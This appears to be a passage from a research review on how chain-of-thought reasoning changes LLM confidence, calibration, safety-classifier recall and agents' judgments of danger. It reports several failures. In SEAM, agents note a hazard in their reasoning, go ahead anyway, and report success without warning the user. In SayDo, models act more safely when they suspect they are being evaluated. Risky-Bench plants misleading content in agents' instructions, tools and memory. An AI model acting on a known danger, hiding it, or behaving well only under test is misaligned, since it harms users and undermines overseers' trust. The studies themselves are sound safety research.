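In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found this kind of certainty in token-based scores. They had three Qwen3 models reason about whether texts were safe or unsafe, sampled 64 responses per text, and recorded the probability the model gave to the final label in each. In 94.6% to 99.8% of responses, that probability was above 99%. On other texts from the same collection, the models chose the right label only 74% to 82% of the time.

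The researchers then replaced a model's reasoning about one text with reasoning that had led it to the opposite label for a different text. The model switched to that label in 92% to 100% of cases, and again gave it a probability close to 1. Once the reasoning has concluded that a text is unsafe, the word "unsafe" is almost certain to come next. The score therefore seems to measure how clearly the reasoning points to a label, and is only weak evidence that the label is right.

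A model can reach a firm conclusion and still state 70% confidence. Its stated confidence can also fail to reflect disagreement between its reasoning chains. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. When they raised its sampling temperature, which makes responses more varied, the share of responses giving the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, but the model's stated confidence stayed at about 50%.

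Its accuracy also stayed at about 37%, so the extra disagreement didn't mean more mistakes. An average over ten chains is only a rough guide to the truth, because it depends partly on the temperature and can't reveal a mistake that all ten chains share.

### The lock-in hypothesis

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* offers an explanation of how longer reasoning could make a model surer of a wrong answer. Its "hypothesis lock-in" model has three stages:

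1. The model makes a first guess, h₀.
2. It writes its reasoning one token at a time, with each token depending on the guess and on everything written so far.
3. It bases its confidence on how consistently the reasoning supports the guess.

If the model's first guess is wrong, its reasoning still supports that guess, and the model treats the argument's consistency as evidence that it is correct. The paper presents a proof that, under these assumptions, confidence rises with the length of the reasoning even when accuracy does not.

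The proof measures consistency as the share of the text that supports the guess. For a chain of t steps:

Cₜ = (number of steps that support h₀) / t

The paper's appendix starts with the case where each step has the same probability, ρ, of supporting the guess. In a chain of t steps, the expected number of supporting steps is then tρ, so the expected share is ρ, whatever the length. If ρ is 80%, the expected share is 80% for a chain of 10 steps or 1,000, so there is no reason for confidence to rise as the chain gets longer.

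To derive a rise in confidence, the appendix then assumes that each step becomes more likely to support the guess as supporting text builds up. This may be true of real models, but it is the main claim the proof was supposed to establish.

Even with that assumption, confidence doesn't have to rise. A model might report 95% confidence if every step supports its guess and 50% otherwise. If the first step has a 60% chance of supporting the guess and the second has a 70% chance, the expected share of supporting steps rises from 60% to 65%, but both steps support the guess only 42% of the time. The model's average confidence therefore falls from 77% after one step to about 69% after two.

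Lock-in would be a more natural result if confidence depended on the number of supporting steps rather than their share. If 80% of the steps support the guess, supporting steps outnumber opposing ones by 6 in a chain of 10 and by 60 in a chain of 100. A model that treated each step as separate evidence would therefore become more confident as it wrote more, which is the double-counting error on a larger scale.

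The paper also reports a small experiment with 47 trick questions. One asks whether all C are A, given that all A are B and all B are C. The researchers set the amount of reasoning through instructions, from "answer directly" to exploring several approaches and checking the work. They then asked each model how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 574 of 1,368 calls produced a valid response to a trick question. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

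| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points |

The gap between confidence and accuracy was largest with no reasoning. It widened from light to medium reasoning, as the lock-in model would predict, but narrowed again with heavy reasoning. Confidence was close to its maximum at every level, so most of the change came from accuracy. There were so few questions that a handful of answers could explain the widening at medium reasoning. The analysis excluded responses without a usable confidence figure, which may have removed the cases where the model was least sure.

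The paper bases its main claim on expected calibration error (ECE), which it reports as 0.044, 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015 for the four levels. These figures can't be right under the paper's own definition, because ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which was at least 0.245. The researchers tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B only without reasoning, so its results don't show the effect of longer reasoning.

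Sarfati and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence that reasoning can strengthen an existing answer. They compared a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model's answers to 302 questions with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the token-based score of the leading answer on 67% of the questions. When the model's answer without reasoning was wrong, it gave the correct answer with reasoning only 4% of the time and the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

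This looks like lock-in, but missing knowledge could also explain it. When the model was wrong, the right answer was usually not among the candidates it was considering, so more reasoning was unlikely to produce it. The increase in confidence also appeared only in the token-based scores, while the model's stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* also proposes a rule, called CABStop, for ending the reasoning before overconfidence grows. At regular intervals, the system asks the model for its answer and its confidence, p̂ₜ. It compares this with a separate estimate of accuracy, α̂ₜ, such as the share of five new continuations that reach the same answer. It stops the reasoning when:

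p̂ₜ − α̂ₜ > δ

The paper suggests setting δ at 0.10 but does not test the rule. If the ten chains from the earlier example are used to estimate accuracy, a chain that ends at 95% "safe" agrees with only 60% of the sample. The gap is 35 points, so the rule stops the reasoning. It then returns "safe" with the original 95% confidence, even though the gap is evidence that this number is too high. It would be safer to return the lower estimate or ask a person.

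The rule may also stop the reasoning too soon. In the Llama-3.1-8B results, the gap was largest before any reasoning, and even light reasoning roughly halved it. The paper acknowledges that the rule also fails when all the continuations make the same mistake, because the estimated accuracy is then too high as well.

### Reasoning past a correct answer

Models sometimes change their answers as they reason, and sometimes they abandon a correct one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) let reasoning models finish a chain of thought, then split it at the line breaks. They gave the model progressively longer parts and made it answer after each one. They call it "harmful overthinking" when the model gives the right answer at some point but ends with a wrong one.

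Qwen3 reached a correct answer during its reasoning but ended with a wrong one on 22.1% of the GPQA science questions and 33.3% of the AIME2025 competition maths problems. Reasoning still raised its overall accuracy on GPQA, from 37.0% with no reasoning to 55.8% with its full chain of thought. Accuracy would have been 77.9% if the model had always stopped at its first correct answer.

No real system could stop there, because it would need to know the right answer already. The figure also overstates how often the model had solved the problem, because GPQA questions have four options and a model that keeps changing its answer will sometimes land on the right one by luck. But luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In tests on questions with images, harmful overthinking was more common when models had to write their own answer (24%) than when they chose from a list (11%), even though lucky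 guesses are harder without a list.

Stopping the image-reading models early, once their answer had stayed the same for five steps, raised the rate of harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4% and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%.

In one example, a model had to count the bricks in a picture. It first gave the correct answer, six, but then wrote falsely that two bricks were missing on the right side and changed its answer to five. A chain of thought adds no new observations, but it can contain sentences that read like observations, and the model may rely on them later. An agent could make the same mistake by writing "this folder contains only temporary files" without opening the folder. Caldarella and colleagues measured only whether answers were correct, so their results don't show whether the models became more confident as they went wrong.

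### When a model writes its confidence into its reasoning

Some developers ask models to state their confidence after each step, so the system can return to an earlier step when confidence drops. This works only if the stated confidence drops when the model makes a mistake. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested this on maths problems with four models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. After each step, the models gave one number for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence that everything so far was correct. Theron used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step in each solution.

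The models' confidence hardly changed when they made mistakes. At the first wrong step, their average confidence that everything so far was correct ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, their confidence was barely better than chance at separating wrong steps from right ones, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56.

The models also underestimated how much small chances of error add up over several steps. If each of six steps has a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all six are right is 74%. At the first wrong step in Qwen2.5-7B's solutions, the model's confidence in the whole chain was on average 9 points higher than its confidence in the individual steps implied. An agent that plans a long series of commands could underestimate their total risk in the same way.

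Theron then replaced the models' confidence figures at the wrong step with either 95% or 10% and let them continue. In one version of the test, the instructions told the models to recheck their work if confidence fell below 50%. Theron also made the same change at steps that were correct. The table shows how often the models went on to reach the right final answer in this version:

| Model | After a wrong step: 95% tag | After a wrong step: 10% tag | After a sound step: 95% tag | After a sound step: 10% tag |
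|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 38.0% | 89.8% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% | 32.5% | 76.2% | 53.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9% | 9.4% | 69.3% | 58.3% |
| Phi-4 | 3.5% | 38.5% | 90.3% | 81.2% |

Low confidence scores led all four models to correct more of their mistakes, even in the version where the instructions didn't mention rechecking. The low scores also led them to abandon correct work, although the effect on Phi-4 in this version was not statistically significant. The models reacted to the scores but could not distinguish justified doubt from unjustified doubt.

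Adding doubt therefore helps only if another system can identify the wrong steps reliably enough. Theron calculates the share of its warnings that must be correct for the benefit to outweigh the damage:

break-even share = loss on sound steps / (gain on wrong steps + loss on sound steps)

For Llama-3.1-8B, this is 22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8), or about 59%. For Phi-4 it is about 21%, and for Mistral-7B about 81%.

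These results support one part of the lock-in model, because they show that a number written early in a solution affects what comes later. They provide no evidence that confidence builds up during reasoning, but confidence was already near its maximum and had little room to rise. Theron also looked for a "ratchet", in which confidence falls after a mistake and then quickly recovers, but found no sign of one in the few cases where confidence fell. None of the four models had the reinforcement learning that produces long reasoning chains, and models with that training might detect more of their own mistakes.

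### What training rewards

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on the confidence a model states, so a model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.6 whether it reports 60% confidence or 95%. The reward therefore gives the model no incentive either to overstate its confidence or to report it accurately.

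Sarfati and colleagues describe a method by Damani and colleagues that adds the Brier score to the reward. If the model states confidence q, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a simple version is:

reward = y − (q − y)²

If a model is right with probability p and reports confidence q, its expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. For the model that is right 60% of the time, the average penalty is 0.24 if it reports 60% and about 0.36 if it reports 95%, so it now scores better by reporting its actual accuracy.

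Yaldiz and colleagues tested how a reward for correctness alone affects token-based confidence scores. On the safe-or-unsafe task, training with this reward raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 74.1% to 89.0% and lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.243 to 0.110. ECE fell because the model was right more often, while its scores stayed bunched near 1. The model was already this certain before the training, which did not correct its overconfidence.

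The researchers then changed the training so that, after a wrong answer, it pushed the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" closer together. ECE fell further, to 0.071, and accuracy stayed about the same. Training the model to give a label with no reasoning produced an even lower ECE of 0.053, with slightly lower accuracy. The two setups differ in both training method and use of reasoning, so we can't tell which made the difference.

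Developers could use a Brier reward to train an agent's risk ratings too, but they would need to know which actions had caused harm. The incentive would also be weak when harm is rare, because the Brier score then barely penalizes even a large underestimate.

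## What reasoning does to judgments of danger

Most of the experiments described so far used questions with right answers. Chegini and colleagues at Apple measured something closer to a risk rating, the probability that a model gives to the label "unsafe" after reading a text. The texts were requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, so the results don't show how well an agent judges its own commands.

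Reasoning made these scores more extreme and worse at catching harmful texts when false alarms had to be rare. Results are more mixed in tests of behaviour, where reasoning prevents some harmful actions and leads to others. But those tests can't show how reasoning changes an agent's confidence, because a model can recognise a danger and go ahead anyway.

### Reading the score after every token

To see how a score changes during reasoning, Chegini and colleagues followed these steps:

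1. They let the model write one token of its chain of thought.
2. They stopped it there and read its scores for "Safe" and "Unsafe", just as they did after a finished chain.
3. They went back to the chain of thought, included one more token, and measured again.

The result is a curve of the scores the model would have given if its reasoning had ended at each point. One such curve, from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, is for the harmless request mentioned earlier, whose "unsafe" score rose from 9% to 99%. The researchers also averaged the curves of all the harmless texts that a model ended up calling unsafe. The average rose steadily towards certainty in every model they plotted. The same happened in hallucination detection, where the model judges whether a source document supports an answer.

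The final scores were also polarized. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama model on examples of safety classification. When it reasoned, most of its scores were below 10% or above 90%, including many of the wrong ones. Without reasoning, many scores fell between 30% and 70%, and its mistakes tended to be less confident.

Reasoning raised this classifier's average accuracy from about 77% to 80.6%. At the default threshold of 50%, it caught 76.9% of harmful texts but flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1% of harmless texts, the classifier caught 13.8% of harmful texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

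This loss of recall happens when some harmless texts end up with scores as high as those of the most harmful ones. With 1,000 harmless texts, a 1% limit on false alarms allows ten. If thirty harmless texts score above 99.9%, the threshold has to be higher still, and many harmful texts will fall below it. Extreme scores alone do not lower recall. If reasoning turned every 70% into 99% and every 30% into 1%, the order of the texts would stay the same, and a higher threshold would give the same recall as before.

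The gap was usually smaller in models without the extra training. The table gives averages over nine collections of texts, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy: no reasoning / reasoning | Recall at 1% false alarms: no reasoning / reasoning | Recall at 15% false alarms: no reasoning / reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 54.5 / 65.8 | 21.7 / 3.5 | 60.2 / 48.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 80.0 / 77.7 | 31.8 / 29.5 | 75.6 / 74.3 |
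| Qwen, 7 billion | 78.6 / 78.9 | 33.5 / 21.7 | 75.2 / 74.0 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 79.4 / 81.9 | 32.6 / 30.4 | 77.9 / 77.3 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 80.5 / 81.8 | 36.1 / 24.1 | 78.1 / 78.1 |

Reasoning lowered recall at the 1% limit in all five models, though by only about 2 points in two of them. Accuracy rose in four models and fell in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the one model the researchers fine-tuned. Before fine-tuning, its recall was almost the same without reasoning (31.8%) and with it (29.5%). Fine-tuning raised recall without reasoning to 40.0% and cut recall with reasoning to 13.8%. Most of the gap therefore came from how this model was trained to reason, and other reasoning models may not share it.

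The limit on false alarms matters just as much. The 1% limit suits a chatbot filter, but an agent about to delete files could reasonably stop more often. At a 15% limit, about one false alarm for every seven harmless actions, the harm from reasoning almost disappeared in every model except the smallest. Whether reasoning hurts an agent's risk scores may therefore depend on how many false alarms its users will tolerate.

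### Why the rising curves exaggerate the effect

The averaged curves cover only false positives, the harmless texts that a model finally labelled "unsafe". Some of the rise therefore comes from choosing cases by their outcome, as with the persistent mistakes in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 texts a 30% chance of being harmful, and 30 of them are. After reasoning about each text, it gives 30 of them a 90% chance, of which 27 are harmful, and the other 70 about a 4% chance, of which 3 are harmful. The scores are calibrated both before and after the reasoning, but afterwards they separate harmful texts from harmless ones far better. However, the scores of the three harmless texts in the high group have risen from 30% to 90%, so a graph of these false positives alone would make the model look increasingly overconfident.

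Comparing results with reasoning on and off avoids this problem because it includes every text. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama before fine-tuning, the counts give a very different impression from the curves. Without reasoning, the model flagged 1,095 harmless texts as dangerous. Reasoning corrected 705 of these mistakes and added 63 new ones, so the total fell to 453. Reasoning therefore cleared most of the harmless texts that the model had first flagged, and the curves show only the ones that stayed flagged.

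This model's overall accuracy still fell by 2.3 points, so if it made far fewer false alarms, it must have missed more of the harmful texts. A graph of false positives can't show that change, which would be the more dangerous one for an agent.

The drop in recall at the 1% limit is therefore the best evidence of harm from reasoning in this study. It doesn't depend on selecting texts by their outcome, and it appeared in all five untrained models as well as the fine-tuned one. However, it concerns token-based scores, and an agent will usually state a number when a developer asks it for a risk rating.

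### Stated confidence and averaged scores

Chegini and colleagues also asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to state its confidence in its label from 0 to 100. At the 1% limit, reasoning raised average recall based on stated confidence from 10.0% to 15.5%, but lowered recall based on token probabilities from 30.6% to 16.8%.

The researchers conclude that token-based scores are much better than stated confidence when false alarms must be rare. Their results clearly support this only when the model did not reason first. With reasoning, the two methods were almost level on average, but stated confidence was much less consistent and caught no harmful texts on four of the nine collections.

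The likely cause is the rounding of stated confidence described earlier, because the two kinds of score ranked texts in a similar order.

Telling two reasoning models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain recovered some of the recall lost with reasoning. On one collection of chatbot requests, the instruction raised token-based recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Recall was still higher without reasoning.

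A simpler remedy was to score each text once with reasoning and once without, then average the two scores. A harmless text that scores 9% without reasoning and 99% with it averages 54%, which ranks it below a harmful text that scores high both times. In hallucination detection, the average was usually as good as the better of the two modes. On questions about COVID-19 research, QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% limit was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average. Reasoning helped on these questions because the model already made few false alarms on them.

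On the safety texts, averaging kept most of the strengths of both modes, but not always all of them. The largest Qwen model's accuracy was 82.2%, higher than in either mode alone. Its recall at the 1% limit was 33.0%, compared with 24.1% with reasoning and 36.1% without.

### Training a classifier without reasoning

In these comparisons, the researchers mostly changed how they used a model after training. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) changed the training instead. A guardrail is a model that screens requests and replies for harmful content. Na trained copies of a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters on the same 127,465 examples. Some copies learned to write reasoning before a verdict, and the others learned to give only the verdict.

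Na scored them with F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged texts that are harmful. The copies that reasoned scored 81.35 out of 100, and the ones that didn't scored 81.42. The comparison is well controlled because the two versions shared a base model, data and training schedule, and Na repeated the training three times for each. The result suggests that the fine-tuned Apple classifier may have been more accurate with reasoning partly because it had learned to rely on reasoning and did worse when it was switched off.

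Na also reports that, at the 1% limit, a small classifier called LeanGuard had 44.8% recall, compared with 10.1% for a guardrail that reasons. This is consistent with the Apple result but is weaker evidence, because LeanGuard also uses a different kind of neural network with different early training, and either difference could explain the gap.

When Na generated the reasoning again and took a majority vote, the verdict changed for only about 5% of texts. Na concludes that the model has already decided and that its reasoning justifies the decision. But the verdicts could also agree because the reasoning reliably leads to the same answer, just as adding up the same column of numbers several times usually gives the same total. Measuring what reasoning contributes requires comparing verdicts with and without it, and in the Apple study hundreds of verdicts differed between the two.

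Most of the texts were also short, with little to work out. Na expects reasoning to be more useful when a judgment depends on several rules or on information from tools, as many of an agent's decisions do.

### When reasoning prevents harmful behaviour

Reasoning seems most useful when a danger becomes visible only after the model combines several facts. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* by spreading a harmful request across a longer document, so that no single part stated all of it, and ending with a neutral question. They measured a "safety ratio", the share of responses that did not fully carry out the hidden request.

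For GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the ratio rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium and 92% at high when the researchers added no other text. When they placed the parts in about 64,000 tokens of unrelated text, the ratio was much lower at every level but rose more with effort, from 12% to 40% to 63%. The increase from medium to high effort is the better test of longer deliberation, because the model already reasoned at length at medium effort. On short inputs, that increase was only one percentage point.

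The safety ratio is a lenient measure because it counts a response as safe unless a grader gives it the highest score for harm. An incomplete or clumsy attempt to help therefore also counts as safe.

A similar benefit appeared in a test of physical danger. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models a picture and a limit on what a robot could do, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". The model had to point to the objects the robot could handle, and it failed if it pointed to a forbidden one. In the main results, models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

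More reasoning lowered the failure rate, especially in smaller models, but OpenAI's models did not consistently improve when reasoning effort rose from medium to high. The researchers then trained a robotics model on 200 examples that listed every object in the picture and marked each as allowed or forbidden before answering. The model broke fewer limits than any other they tested, and its chains of thought became half as long. The training also rewarded it for respecting the limits, so the improvement can't be attributed to shorter reasoning alone. The result still suggests that checking each object matters more than reasoning at length.

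Jindal and colleagues also tested whether models could predict the effect of an action, which is closer to what an agent must do. The best models identified the most likely type of injury in a written scenario about 92% of the time, but correctly predicted whether a proposed action would remove, reduce or increase the risk only 74% of the time. The reasoning-effort experiment used the pointing task, so it doesn't show whether reasoning would improve these predictions.

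### When reasoning makes behaviour worse

If an agent reasons from false information, reasoning for longer may only make it more likely to take the wrong action. In *Risky-Bench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that order food, book services in shops and arrange travel. In each task, the researchers planted misleading content in one of five places and checked whether the agent broke a safety rule as a result. Four of the agents could run with reasoning on or off.

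The effect depended on where the misleading content was:

| Source of the misleading content | Effect of turning reasoning on |
|---|---|
| The agent's own system instructions | More failures for all four agents in all three settings, by up to 42 percentage points |
| Results returned by the agent's tools | More failures in most cases |
| Content the agent came across, such as product descriptions | Mixed, with mostly small changes |
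| The user's request | Fewer failures for Kimi-K2 (by 2 to 16 points), more for Qwen-Plus (by 14 to 30) |
| The agent's memory of earlier tasks | Fewer failures for Claude Haiku 4.5 (by 8 points), more for Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that agents treat their instructions and tools as trustworthy and use reasoning to build a case for obeying them. The pattern fits this explanation, but the researchers measured only how often the agents failed, not how dangerous the agents thought the actions were. Some differences are also very small. Each combination of setting and source had 50 tasks, so a change of 2 percentage points is a single task.

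The effect of reasoning may also depend on the model's size. In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,128 harmful requests to Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning. Reasoning made answers more harmful in the smallest model and in the largest, which has 235 billion parameters, but less harmful in medium-sized models. The researchers attribute the largest model's result to a strong tendency to help, in which a capable model treats a malicious request as a legitimate problem to solve.

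Another test of the same family doesn't fully agree. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared the two modes in four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. With reasoning on, all four gave unsafe answers more often:

| Model size | Unsafe answers without reasoning | Unsafe answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
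| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase in the largest of these was too small to rule out chance. The two studies used different requests and graders, and the second did not test the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, so reasoning could still help at those sizes. But the claim that reasoning helps medium-sized models is based on one set of requests.

Newer models show mixed effects as well. In *RT-Safe* (2026), agents had to complete tasks in a physical environment that kept changing while they thought. Raising reasoning effort from low to medium increased the collision count from 20.0 to 29.8 for OpenAI's Astra and from 25.3 to 33.0 for Anthropic's Fable. For OpenAI's Sol, the count fell from 36.8 to 28.2, then rose to 31.5 at a higher setting. Each result comes from 36 attempts. Astra and Fable also completed more tasks at medium effort, so they may have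 collided more partly because they kept going longer. Time spent reasoning can also be dangerous in itself when the environment changes in the meantime.

### Recognising a danger and acting anyway

A harmful action doesn't show that the agent thought it was safe. Fu and colleagues looked at the reasoning of a smaller model, GPT-oss-20b, and separated two ways of failing. In one, the model put the harmful request together but did not recognise it as harmful. In the other, it gave a warning and complied anyway. These are the results for documents of 16,000 tokens:

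| Reasoning effort | Safe responses | Did not recognise the harm | Warned but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Extra effort greatly reduced the cases in which the model failed to recognise harm. It had less effect on the cases in which the model recognised the harm and complied anyway, so their share of all unsafe responses rose from 22% at low effort to 43% at high effort.

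The same gap appears in agents that operate a computer by reading the screen. *SEAM* (2026) used tasks in which the danger becomes clear only when the agent combines information from different screens. In one, the agent books an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker. When asked whether to continue, agents with reasoning turned on said to stop on 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and on only 9% to 15% of similar harmless ones.

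But when the agents carried out the tasks, they often went ahead despite the danger. In 81% to 87% of one DeepSeek model's harmful runs, the agent wrote down the conflict in its reasoning before confirming the action. The figure was 62% for Qwen3.8-Max and 50% for GLM-5.3-Flash. The agents then reported success without telling the user about the danger. These percentages cover only runs that ended in harm, so they don't show how often the agents caused harm. Without reasoning, the agents read the same facts but did not connect them.

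In these tests, reasoning improved agents' judgments of danger, but agents could still act against those judgments. A low risk rating can't explain why an agent goes ahead just after writing that the scan is dangerous. The written reasoning may not reflect everything that drove the decision, as *SEAM* also cautions, but the answers to the direct question support the same conclusion. This kind of failure is common enough that *Mind the GAP* (2026) defines a measure that counts cases where an agent's reasoning mentions a risk and the agent then makes a forbidden tool call.

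Safe answers in conversation are also a poor guide to safe actions. *SayDo* (2026) tested six recent models on the same laboratory hazards in a chat and in a simulation where they controlled a robot step by step. On a task with a spilled culture, the models chose an unsafe action in 37% of chats and 98% of simulated runs. On a task involving a fridge, the figures were 18% and 50%. One hazard caused few problems in either setting. Results for harmful text requests, such as those from Gao and colleagues, may therefore be weak evidence of how reasoning affects the same models' actions.

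### Safer behaviour without better estimates

An agent can also become safer without becoming better at judging risk. Suppose an agent faces 100 harmful and 100 harmless actions. Without reasoning, it refuses 60 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. With reasoning, it refuses 80 of the harmful ones and 30 of the harmless ones. It now takes half as many harmful actions, but it could have achieved the same result by keeping its old risk ratings and refusing at a lower level of risk. Refusing 80 harmful actions and still only 10 harmless ones would be evidence that it had become better at telling them apart.

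*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compares chatbot models' responses to harmful and harmless requests with reasoning on and off. For 70% to 97% of requests, turning reasoning on did not change whether the model usually complied or refused, in part because models often seem to make that choice very early. None of the four models improved on both kinds of request. Three became more willing to comply with both, and GPT-oss-20b became more likely to refuse both.

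This affects how to read the rising safety ratios that Fu and colleagues found in models from the same GPT-oss family. They compared effort levels using harmful requests, so their results can't rule out that the models also refused more harmless ones. The models failed to recognise harm less often, which suggests that their judgment did improve, but it is uncertain by how much. The direct questions in *SEAM* are more informative, because *SEAM* pairs each harmful task with a harmless counterpart.

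Agents may also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. In *SayDo*, one DeepSeek model acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous runs where it mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation, and in 39% of the other hazardous runs. For Kimi K3, the rates were 25% and 38%. These are correlations, and the models may have suspected a test more often on easier tasks. But a longer chain of thought gives a model more chances to notice a test, and any improvement that depends on noticing one would disappear in real use.

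An agent's refusals don't show whether its risk estimates are calibrated. It could put the risk of harmful actions at 6% or 96% and still refuse all of them while refusing no harmless ones. Developers need these estimates to set different limits for different kinds of damage.

### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have varied an agent's thinking budget and compared its stated probability of harm with what happened when it acted. Existing work covers parts of this. Chegini and colleagues tracked how scores changed during reasoning, but for texts that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Researchers have also varied the thinking budget when models rate their own actions.

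*NEXUS* shows that developers can calibrate risk estimates for agents' plans. Using a fitted curve to convert the raw scores into probabilities reduced the expected calibration error by a factor of about 6.5. But a separate scorer, not the agent, produced these estimates, and the 428 test cases were artificial.

The most suitable method comes from work on ordinary decisions. In *ThinkJev*, Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) had Qwen models choose between fixed options in tasks such as comparing dates and counting. They let a model write one chain of thought, cut it off at several points between 128 and 2,048 tokens, and measured the probability of each option at every point. Each measurement shows how the model would have answered had it stopped reasoning there. On the multi-step decisions they created, the accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter model rose from 52.3% with no reasoning to 87.5% with a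 full chain.

Ding and colleagues also correct the probabilities separately for each budget, using temperature scaling, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme by an amount fitted to labelled examples. In a test of harm judgments, comparing the size of this correction across budgets would show whether longer reasoning makes a model more overconfident. The correction would not fix the problem that Chegini and colleagues found, because with only two labels it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. A harmless action that scored above most harmful ones would still score above them.

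Researchers could apply this to agents by running each proposed command in a disposable copy of the computer. Before each run, the agent would estimate the probability of harm under several reasoning budgets, with the same information available each time. The researchers would then record whether the command did damage, and score the estimates for calibration and for recall at a fixed false-alarm rate.

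The main obstacle is that harm is rare. If one command in a hundred does damage, 10,000 commands will produce only about 100 harmful cases. Researchers could include more dangerous commands, but an agent that expects ordinary work would then seem to underestimate the risk, so they would have to give the harmless cases more weight in the scoring to restore the normal rate. They would also need to separately test agents that can use their budget to inspect files, since inspection gives them new evidence.

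## Decisions made before the reasoning starts

Under the lock-in model, an AI begins with a guess and then writes reasoning to support it. Researchers can look for this guess by examining the AI's internal state just before it writes its first word of reasoning. If they can already predict from that state what the AI will do, it may have decided before it began to reason, which is called pre-commitment.

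Pre-commitment matters for agents because reasoning that only defends a decision can't serve as a safety check. An agent that has already decided to delete a folder could still write several careful-looking paragraphs about the risks. The experiments in this section measured choices, such as whether a model uses a tool or refuses a request, not risk ratings or stated confidence.

### Probes and steering

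As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers contain what the model has worked out so far, but people can't read them directly. A linear probe turns them into a prediction. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and w·x is the sum. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%. Researchers find the weights using examples where they know what the model went on to do, then test the probe on different examples.

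A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the decision, but not that the model uses this information. Activation steering tests whether it does. Researchers take the average activations from cases where the model used a tool and subtract the average from cases where it didn't. The result, v, is a direction that separates the two groups. They then add a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running:

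x′ = x + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards using a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. If the model's choices change, the direction has some influence on them.

### Predicting a tool call

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used both methods on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They gave the models requests from two test sets, When2Call and BFCL, along with descriptions of the available tools. Each model could call a tool or do something else, such as answer directly or ask for missing details.

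The researchers first let the models reason and act normally, and recorded their choices. They then trained separate probes on the activations from different moments, starting just before the first token of reasoning.

Probes could already predict the choice before the reasoning started, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both test sets and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The probes became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered until they were almost perfect at the end. The predictions from before the reasoning matched those from the end in more than 80% of cases.

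Some of these choices were easy, which makes the result less surprising. BFCL includes requests that none of the available tools can fulfil, and some When2Call requests come with no tools. A probe could do well on these cases by detecting that no tool fits. The model would probably make the same choice however carefully it reasoned.

### Changing the decision

Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models on 100 new cases for each direction and test set. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed each model's original choice. GLM-Z1-9B has no results without reasoning because they could not switch its reasoning off.

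| Model and test set | Pushed towards a tool, with reasoning | Pushed towards a tool, without reasoning | Pushed away from a tool, with reasoning | Pushed away from a tool, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 29% | 49% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 27% | 26% | 20% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | – | 11% | – |
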